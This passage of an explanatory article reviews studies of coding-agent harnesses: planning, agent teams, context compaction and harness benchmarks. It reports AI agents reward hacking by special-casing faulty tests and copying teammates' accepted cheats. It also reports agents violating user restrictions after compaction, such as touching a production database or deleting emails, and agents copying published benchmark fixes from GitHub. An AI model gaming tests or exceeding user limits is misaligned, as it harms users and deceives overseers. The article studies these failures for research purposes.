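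Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, measured the effect of worktrees by comparing a single agent with a team made up of a manager and several "engineer" agents. The engineers either had their own worktrees or shared a folder under instructions not to interfere with each other. On reproducing the code of research papers, the single agent scored 57.2%, the team in a shared folder 55.5%, and the team with worktrees 63.3%. The scores for writing Python libraries, in the same order, were 53.1%, 56.1% and 59.1%. The library tasks come with files and tests that show how to divide the work, which may be why instructions alone helped there.

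### Planning switched on and off

Fan and colleagues held their harness constant and ran four models with and without the planning component. Each model attempted every task once in each condition. The table gives success rates and the average cost per task:

| | SWE-bench Verified, no plan | With plan | Terminal-Bench 2.1, no plan | With plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6%, $0.02 | 25.2%, $0.09 | 9.0%, $0.08 | 13.5%, $0.14 |
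| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6%, $0.25 | 44.0%, $0.34 | 28.1%, $0.38 | 28.1%, $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8%, $3.31 | 65.8%, $2.33 | 46.1%, $2.52 | 44.9%, $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 39.3%, $3.71 | 37.1%, $2.22 |

Only the smallest model's gain on SWE-bench Verified was statistically significant. For that model, having a plan cut the share of runs that ended without an edit from 68.6% to 27.8% and raised the median run length from five steps to 40. The plan seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model from stopping too early.

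On SWE-bench Verified, planning shortened the median run for the two strongest models, from 108 to 74 steps for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. This was mostly because the models ran fewer checks after an edit. Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant, since success hardly changed. The three larger models never did better with a plan, but their scores dropped by up to 2.6 points, which is too little to show harm, because Liu and Han cite a study in which repeated runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points.

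The models without the component could still plan in their reasoning, so the experiment measures the value of a stored plan that the harness keeps showing to the model. Most SWE-bench tasks require a single repair. A task list might help more on a job with several parts, like time-zone support, where an agent can forget a whole part, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Whether parallel work saves time

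People give three main reasons for using several agents: they can work at the same time, each starts with a context free of irrelevant text, and one can check another's work.

Geng and Neubig's teams scored higher than a single agent with all three models, but they also took longer:

| | One agent | Team | Team's running time | Team's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 1.15 times | 2.0 times |
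| Research papers, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.23 times | 1.7 times |
| Research papers, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 1.20 times | 2.4 times |
| Python libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 2.29 times | 4.3 times |
| Python libraries, GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 1.59 times | 2.9 times |
| Python libraries, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.54 times | 2.8 times |

The gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points in the paper's summary are the MiniMax results. The other gains were between 3.6 and 7.4 points. The engineers worked in parallel, but the manager merged their changes one at a time, with tests at each stage, and that took up the time saved.

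Part of the team's higher score may come from doing more work. On the research papers, the single agent stopped after an average of about 67 of its 100 allowed iterations, while the team used 168. Raising the single agent's limit to 200 made little difference, but a higher limit can't help an agent that stops before reaching it. Making the single agent continue after it stopped would have been a more informative comparison.

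On the Python libraries, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four. Which parts the manager assigned also mattered. In one library, many tests depended on a file called `autodiff.py`. A team whose manager assigned that file passed 34.3% of the tests, compared with 8.7% for a team whose manager never assigned it. The single agent, which left the file unfinished, passed 17.4%. On the booking site, the equivalent mistake would be to assign parts 3 and 4 while nobody writes `formatTime`.

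### Clean contexts and lost information

A subagent's separate context can greatly reduce how much text the main agent reads. If a search returns 40,000 tokens and the main agent has 30 steps left, it rereads the results at each step, for a total of 1.2 million tokens, unless the harness shortens the history. If a subagent runs the search and returns a 1,000-token report, the main agent reads 30,000. The net saving is smaller because the subagent has to process the search results itself. A separate search run can also find more, as it did in Xu and colleagues' interface experiment.

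The drawback is that the main agent loses whatever the report omits, and the subagent lacks whatever the task message omits. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, measured how much this matters when two parts depend on each other. They built 155 pairs of requests for the same repository. In some pairs, both requests require changes to the same code, and simply combining two separate solutions fails. In the others, the two parts have to agree on an interface, like the order of the arguments to `formatTime`. These are Claude Opus 4.8's results on 85 of the pairs, with cost relative to a single agent:

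| | Same code | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent that gives each request to a subagent | 58%, cost 1.58 | 77%, cost 1.18 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54%, cost 1.18 | 77%, cost 1.12 |
| Two agents in parallel, each with its own request | 16%, cost 1.17 | 57%, cost 1.14 |
| The same, with messages | 20%, cost 1.42 | 63%, cost 1.43 |
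| The same, with messages and both requests | 56%, cost 2.74 | 83%, cost 1.31 |

The researchers excluded pairs of independent requests, so these figures apply to work split where one part depends on the other. The row with subagents is closest to ordinary use because the main agent knows both requests. The loss was modest for Claude Opus 4.8. Across six combinations of harness and open model, tested on all 155 pairs, average success fell from 60% to 46% on shared code and from 72% to 59% on shared interfaces.

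Much of the gap between one agent and two parallel ones comes from missing information. Telling each agent the other's request raised success on shared code from 20% to 56%. A main agent can provide this information by describing the neighbouring parts in every task message. But written detail may not always be enough. In *The Specification Gap*, a 2026 study that split code between two agents, the pair scored 25 to 30 points below a single agent even when the specification named the data structures to use.

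In 58% of the failures where agents worked in parallel on shared code, each agent's change passed its own tests, but no combination of the two changes passed both sets. Nearly all of these cases produced a merge conflict. In 53% of the failures on shared interfaces, the changes merged without a conflict but didn't match in a name, an argument or the shape of the data. Messages between the agents often didn't prevent these failures. Some agents agreed on a correct design, but each then left the merging to the other.

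Having the agents work in turn avoided most of these failures at little extra cost, although the later agent sometimes overwrote the earlier one's code. Showing the later agent the edit history doubled the share of hand-offs with overwriting, from 15% to 30%. The agents often treated the earlier edits as failed attempts at their own task.

How the parts of a task connect also affects which way of sharing information uses the fewest tokens. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that requiring teams of eight to use shared files cut their output tokens by about 42% on work that otherwise needed many messages. The same requirement increased token use on work where each part followed from the one before.

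### Independent checks and shared errors

A second agent can catch a mistake that the first one missed. In a test on eight Python libraries, Geng and Neubig's agent teams scored 60.2% when the manager reviewed the code in every round and 55.1% when the engineers checked their own work. The reviews raised the running time from 2,244 to 3,689 seconds.

The benefit depends on the two agents making different mistakes. If each misses 10% of faults independently, both will miss only 1%, but the second check adds nothing if they miss the same faults. Suppose the main agent tells one subagent to write `formatTime` and another to test it, and both messages say that New York is at `-05:00`. The tests will pass, and guests will still see the wrong time in July. A reviewer that gets the programmer's original request has a better chance of noticing the error.

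### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad solutions from each other. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the test pass, for instance by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input. It could instead act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting that the test was faulty.

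Agents in teams could open a file with their teammates' submissions from the previous round. The harness labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so a successful cheat was labelled "accepted". In later experiments, Vaid planted a real cheat in this file and changed one feature at a time, such as its label. The first 14 experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

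When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Among other models, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time when it saw one accepted cheat, compared with 9% without one, and gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58% of the time, compared with 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

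Labelling a cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%. In another, a reviewer agent running the same model read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied the approach, because the rejected code still contained a way to pass.

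Handing work to an agent with a fresh context reduced the effect of an earlier accepted cheat. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid assigned only the planted agents' behaviour, so this comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments that changed a single label. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

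No honest solution could pass the tests, which made cheating unusually tempting. Most tests in ordinary projects are correct, so these rates do not predict how often deployed agents cheat. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents more often (48 of 84) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84).

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the harness had accepted a cheat. When a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

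## Staying on course when the context fills up

Time-zone support for the booking site could easily take an agent 40 steps, and the model reads the whole conversation again at each one. The total input depends on three numbers: the preamble of instructions and tool definitions (P tokens), the text that each step adds (d tokens), and the number of steps (n). The first step reads P tokens, the second P + d, the third P + 2d, and so on, which adds up to:

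```text
total input = nP + d × n(n − 1)/2
```

With a preamble of P = 15,000 tokens, d = 2,000 tokens added per step and n = 40 steps, the preamble accounts for 600,000 tokens and the growing conversation for 1.56 million, or 2.16 million in total. A job of 80 steps would need 7.52 million, about 3.5 times as much, because the conversation's token count grows roughly with the square of n.

The context window limit applies to each step separately. At the 40th step, the model reads 93,000 tokens, which fits easily into a window of one million. At this rate, the window would fill after about 490 steps, or after 93 steps if it held 200,000 tokens. A single command that prints a very long log can make it fill much sooner.

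### What caching changes

Only 93,000 of those 2.16 million tokens in the 40-step job are new, and the rest are repeats. Providers store the results of their computation on a text and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text, so the other 2.07 million tokens can come from this cache. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the whole input costs as much as about 300,000 uncached tokens.

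Caching does not free any room in the window, and the model still has to find what matters in all that text. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) explains that an edit to the history also normally forces the provider to recompute everything after it. If the harness waits until step 30 to delete the 2,000 tokens that step 5 added, the provider has to recompute about 46,000 tokens that it could have taken from the cache. Deleting many old results at once therefore requires less recomputation than deleting them one at a time.

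### Ways to shorten the history

| Remedy | What the model can still use | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting long outputs | The beginning and end of each output | An error message in the middle |
| Dropping old tool results | The calls themselves, and a note that the results are gone | Results it cannot reproduce, such as a log that has since changed |
| Compaction | A summary, often with the latest messages | Reasons, rejected approaches, restrictions |
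| Notes in files | Whatever the agent wrote down | Anything it did not think to write down |
| Version-control history | Every committed change and its message | Failed attempts it never committed, and what the user said |

Compaction replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, which the model usually writes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses start compaction when the window is 90–95% full. The model has to write the summary before it is clear what information later steps will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that each later summary builds on the previous one, so repeated compaction can only discard more.

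Harnesses often combine these methods. Rombaut found that OpenCode first drops old tool outputs and then summarizes, while OpenHands shortens what the model sees but keeps the complete record. Handing a search to a subagent also keeps the search results out of the main conversation.

Notes and version control store information outside the conversation. On the booking site, the agent could record in `NOTES.md` why it chose time-zone names over offsets. After a compaction, it could read that file and run `git log` and `git diff` to see what it had already changed.

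A stored copy only helps if the agent opens it. Fan and colleagues gave models a tool for bringing back dropped results, but the models rarely used it and solved no more tasks. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where the file was, but found no clear improvement for any model they tested.

### Running out of room and using a long context poorly

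An agent that fills its context window may have to stop before it finishes its task. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two ways of handling this, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a window of only 20,480 tokens. In one condition, the harness sent the full conversation and stopped when it no longer fit. In the other, the harness began shortening old tool results when the window was half full. It kept the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones.

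| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

The shortened history helped because it made room in the context window. If it had helped mainly by removing distracting text, it should have helped in the largest window too. It recovered only about half of the loss caused by the small window. The second condition also included warnings about repeated failures and some fixes for faulty commands, which may account for part of the improvement. Lewis did not compare the shortened history with compaction.

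Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most of the benefit of managing the context came from preventing overflow, and dropping old results before summarizing was the most efficient method.

A model can also use a long context poorly even with plenty of room left. A 2025 report by Hong and colleagues, cited by Salle and colleagues, found that performance falls as the input grows, even when the relevant information is present. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included a required incident number every time. The conversations reached only about 35,000 tokens. Gemma 4 31B broke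 almost no rules, so the problem is not universal. Several of the other models were already old.

Newer models are good at recalling facts from long sessions. In *CTXAgent* (2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored at the top of the recall scale whether or not they trimmed their own history. Trimming still cut costs by 26% for OpenAI's Astra and 17% for Anthropic's Fable in one set of sessions. But in a recall test, the model is prompted to look for a particular fact, while it has to follow a prohibition without being reminded.

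Models differ in how well they decide when to compact their context. Devoto and colleagues let models choose when to compact while answering questions about government finances. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% this way and 21% with automatic compaction. The gains shrank as the limit increased. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted in only 4% of tasks. Some models compacted far too early unless they were told to wait until the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically started at 29% of a 128,000-token limit. At that limit and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction.

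### How a summary can change the plan

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, followed one decision through a compaction. A user had asked an agent to clean up text copied with the mouse from a terminal program. The agent worked out that an extension could intercept the program's copy function and decided to write one, but the context filled up before it wrote any code. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from that moment many times with the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, and varied what replaced the history:

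| What replaced the history | Runs that followed the original plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no compaction) | 15 of 15 |
| All user and agent messages word for word, with shortened tool calls | 24 of 35 |
| A summary by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A short digest put together by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |

The history was already close to 176,000 tokens long, so length alone did not make this model abandon its plan. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the harness does not show to the summarizing model. In 26 of the 35 summaries, the summarizing model wrote without qualification that an extension could not do what the agent had planned. Some agents then treated this claim as something they had confirmed themselves. Others checked the code again and found the original solution. A summary's conclusion about the extension had no clear link to whether the agent kept the plan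 in that run.

GPT-6.1 Terra kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs when it had the word-for-word record and in none of 20 when it had a summary. But the evidence comes from one decision in one session, and Woolford designed the method that did best.

False statements in a summary can also cause failures directly. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in the summary, and 22 of those entries had no support in any earlier output. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that summaries sometimes contain permissions or restrictions that nothing in the history supports.

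Benchmark scores may not show such damage. Salle and colleagues ran long tasks in OpenCode and triggered compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting. On reproducing research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. In these benchmarks the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can recover much of what a summary omits by reading its own files.

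### Which instructions survive

Rules often exist only in the conversation, so an agent can lose them when its context is compacted into a summary. In one benchmark by Salle and colleagues, the agent must rebuild a program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. Agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules do not explain why they began.

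Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users gave 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

The summarizing prompts do include instructions to keep such rules. OpenAI's prompt for Codex, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), calls for "important context, constraints, or user preferences". Salle and colleagues suspect that models favour information needed to continue the task, and an agent can continue without a record of what it must not do.

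In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses. They inserted rules into long conversations, and on average only 17% survived compaction. Of 126 restrictions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%. Most of the summarizing models were small open ones, and many of the conversations were made by joining unrelated ones, so the 19% overall loss that Salle and colleagues found is probably closer to ordinary use. Rules survived more often if they came late in the conversation or if the user called them important, but neither made them survive reliably.

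### "Do not touch the production database"

Suppose the programmer's first message asks for time-zone support and adds, "Do not touch the production database." The agent writes a migration, a script that adds a time-zone column to the hotels table, and tests it on a local copy. Much later, the harness compacts the conversation, and the model writes this summary:

```text
Goal: show check-in times in each hotel's time zone.
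Done: wrote the migration and tested it on a local copy.
      Updated the confirmation page and emails. All tests pass.
Next: apply the migration so that hotels can choose their zone.
      Connection settings are in .env.
```

The summary describes the completed work accurately but omits the restriction. The settings in `.env` point to the production database, so when the agent runs `npm run migrate`, it changes the live hotels table. The command succeeds, and nothing in the code, the tests or the git history shows that the agent has broken a rule. Claude Code gives the agent the location of the full transcript after compaction, but this agent has no reason to check it.

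In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured this kind of failure in seven models with nine rules. No model broke a rule while it was in context, but after one compaction, they did so in 30% of runs. They broke a rule against deleting tables in a production database in only three of 21 runs (14%), but models often refuse obviously destructive commands even without a rule. They broke organization-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, in 50% of runs. A routine migration looks harmless, so the booking agent's risk may be closer to 50%. However, Chen used very short summaries, which lose more information than ordinary ones.

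Another of Chen's tests shows that the missing rules caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary left them out, and in none when Chen put them back into the same summary.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, described telling the agent OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watching it delete emails. Her account inspired a similar experiment by Wang and colleagues, who asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when a message told it only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the restriction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails.

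A harness can keep restrictions out of the text that it summarizes. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect restrictions from the user's messages into a separate list, and they added this list after each summary. More than 90% of the restrictions survived. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness did not summarize. An instruction file offers similar protection in Codex, because Codex reinserts its initial context after compaction.

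Restoring a rule does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. If `.env` had contained only the password for a test database, the booking agent could not have used those settings to change the live database, whatever the summary left out.

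## How much the harness contributes

A task list or a shortened history changes one part of a harness. Developers and leaderboards often make a broader claim, that a better harness makes a better agent even when the model stays the same. The argument for it has four steps:

1. A model can act only through its harness, so the harness can help it or hold it back.
2. With the same model and tasks, agents in different harnesses get different scores.
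3. The harnesses cause those differences, rather than chance or the way the test was set up.
4. A harness that does better with one model also does better with others.

A model needs a harness to act. Guo and colleagues treat an agent's performance as a property of the model and harness together, which leaves open whether any harness is better than another with every model.

### The evidence for large differences

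*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested six harnesses on the same 106 tasks with each of eight models. Average scores ranged from 52.4 out of 100 for the worst harness, OpenClaw, to 76.2 for the best, NanoBot, a gap of 23.8 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested five harnesses on 350 software issues in eight programming languages. The pass rate varied between harnesses by 12.5 points with GLM 5.1 and by 27.4 points with Qwen 3.6-flash.

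Vendors can report much smaller gains. Liu and Han cite Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, which advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code when its own model runs in its own harness. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system that automatically revises a harness. Starting from one with only a shell, the system reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and the revised harness carried over to other model families.

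The 23.8-point gap is a difference in scores, not pass rates. Each score multiplies how much of the task the agent completed by another language model's rating of how well the agent worked. Completion alone still differed by 21.6 points, so the ratings do not explain the gap. But only 22 of the 106 tasks were software engineering tasks.

The ranking also failed to hold in a revised version of the benchmark, for which Yao and colleagues ran seven harnesses with ten models. On the 274 general tasks, NanoBot came last with six of the ten models, while OpenClaw came first with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best and worst harnesses were 5 to 10 points apart with most models, but 39 points apart with Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks, models and scoring had all changed, so the reversal does not show that the first ranking was wrong.

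### Chance and unequal adapters

Many harness comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much an agent's score varies across repeated runs. The same agent's pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. It still varied when they set the model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from the model's output. They warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise, and Zhipu's 2.4 points are in that range.

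Noise of this size cannot explain a 27.4-point gap. Zheng and colleagues later ran seven harnesses with three models, three times each, and the largest gap between average pass rates was still 24.3 points.

A harness can also score badly because of the way researchers connect it to a benchmark. SWE-bench grades a patch, but OpenClaw is a general assistant that normally finishes a task with a message. Zheng and colleagues first used a minimal adapter, which required the model to write the patch as text in its final message. Many patches had a wrong line number or faulty context and did not apply, and OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 scored 19.1%. With a full adapter, the agent edited the files and the benchmark's software computed the patch from the changes. The same model in the same harness scored 73.4%.

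The 27.4-point gap comes from a comparison that used only full adapters, so the 19.1% figure is not part of it. But if an adapter can change a score by 54 points, smaller flaws in some of the full adapters could account for a few points of the difference between harnesses.

### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

Liu and Han asked whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some of the runs with nothing changed. Every model had at least one rerun, and five had reruns in all three harnesses.

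They divided SWE-bench Verified into two sets. One contains the 45 tasks that human annotators expected to take more than an hour, where a harness might matter most. The other contains 447 easier tasks, 445 of which they could score. It is large enough to set limits on small differences, but only four of the models ran on it. These are the numbers of hard tasks solved in each run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
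|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

No harness leads consistently. In the first run of HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode, but in the second, each of the three harnesses solved 24. Averaged over the seven models, the harnesses' scores differed by at most 1.5 points, and all the differences were compatible with zero.

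On the larger set, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model. Claude Code sends the most instructions and tool definitions of the three harnesses and mini-SWE-agent sends the fewest, yet Claude Code led by only 0.2 points when averaged over the four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

Two runs with the same pass rate can solve different tasks. On the hard set, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did a typical change of harness. Switching models changed 26%. When only one of two harnesses solved a task, which one did was also mostly luck. In the two Qwen models' runs, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of the same two harnesses solved a task in each of the two runs. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one the second time in seven.

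*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that two harnesses running a Qwen model solved nearly the same number of the 413 test issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. Much of the harnesses' apparent specialization could be chance, because in Liu and Han's data a rerun on the larger set changed 6% to 13% of outcomes, which would be 25 to 54 issues out of 413.

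A single run can also mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap when that run is taken alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

The hard set is too small to settle most comparisons of two harnesses with one model. A real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time with 45 tasks, whereas a difference of about 5 points would be significant four times in five with 445 tasks. Liu and Han's results therefore don't rule out that the choice of harness changes a particular model's score by a few points.

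### Exceptions in both directions

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The most likely cause is a limit of 32,000 tokens on a single reply. When a reply reached a limit in Claude Code, the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. When Liu and Han left out tasks where either harness in a comparison had hit a limit or lost its run to a technical fault, OpenCode trailed Claude Code by only 3.4 points and mini-SWE-agent by 4.6.

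Tests of two possible fixes gave weaker evidence. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the number of successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). Giving OpenCode the prompt to continue that Claude Code uses made no detectable difference.

OpenCode did best with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It solved 27 of the hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, which put OpenCode 14 points ahead. On the larger set, its lead was under 2 points and could have been due to chance. A team would have chosen OpenCode if it had tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, but rejected it after testing only Qwen3.8-27B.

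Liu and Han also varied Claude Code itself, using Claude Opus 5 on the hard tasks. The unmodified harness solved 35 or 36 of the 45 tasks. It solved 36 and 37 without its editing tools, and 34 without its shell. A release from a year earlier solved 34. Liu and Han also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, in which a fixed model showed no significant gain across 35 consecutive releases of one harness, while its token use nearly doubled.

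The results also held outside software repair, though Liu and Han tested this mainly with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Why the agents worked offline

The published fixes for SWE-bench tasks are on GitHub, and agents had internet access in Liu and Han's early runs. Agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts, and in 310 of these they then edited a file. Those using Claude models did so in 4 of 445.

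The DeepSeek and Qwen agents passed 96% of the attempts in which they had fetched the fix, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. A harness with better web tools could have scored higher just by making the answer easier to find. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked all network access except to the model and a software package server.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, had the same problem when they repaired SWE-bench Pro. One model had copied the published solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them after they blocked the site. Cutting off internet access does not always prevent copying. Zheng and colleagues found that the local git history in many of their test environments contained later versions of the project, including the fix. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate fell by 8 points after they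 removed those versions.

### The harness test in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of the repaired benchmark, with one counted attempt per task:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Of the six differences between harnesses for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only the 1.7-point difference between Kimi K3's scores in pi and OpenCode was statistically significant. Inkling did clearly worse in pi, where it solved 21 of the 51 hardest tasks, compared with 29 in mini-SWE-agent and 32 in OpenCode.

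The researchers then divided the variance in outcomes, which measures how much success and failure vary across all the attempts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which task it was | 31.7% |
| Which model | 2.65% |
| Which harness | 0.29% |
| Particular pairings of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Everything else, including chance | 65.0% |

A harness can account for a small share of the variance and still make a difference that most users would care about. If one harness solved 92% of the tasks and another 84%, the variance between them would be 0.04² = 0.0016 and the total variance would be 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.106, so the choice of harness would account for only about 1.5% of the variance. The 0.29% is likewise a share of the variance in outcomes, not the share of an agent's success that comes from the harness. It is more informative to compare the harness with the model,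 which accounted for about nine times as much variance.

That ratio depends on what the researchers chose to compare. Two of the three models solved nearly everything, which left little room for a harness to help. Adding a weaker model would have raised the model's share, and adding a badly designed harness would have raised the harness's share. Another benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, gave similar results, though mostly from single runs. According to Liu and Han, its scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model held fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness held fixed.

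### Differences in cost

The choice of harness can change the cost of a task much more than its chance of success. Liu and Han calculated the average cost of an attempt from list prices. Where a cell has two values, they come from two runs:

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard set | ¥1.81, ¥2.09 | ¥0.97, ¥1.06 | ¥0.56, ¥0.52 |
| HY4-Preview, hard set | ¥2.86, ¥2.42 | ¥4.13, ¥3.20 | ¥2.41, ¥1.63 |
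| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard set | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | ¥0.143 | ¥0.148 | ¥0.147 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard set | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 |

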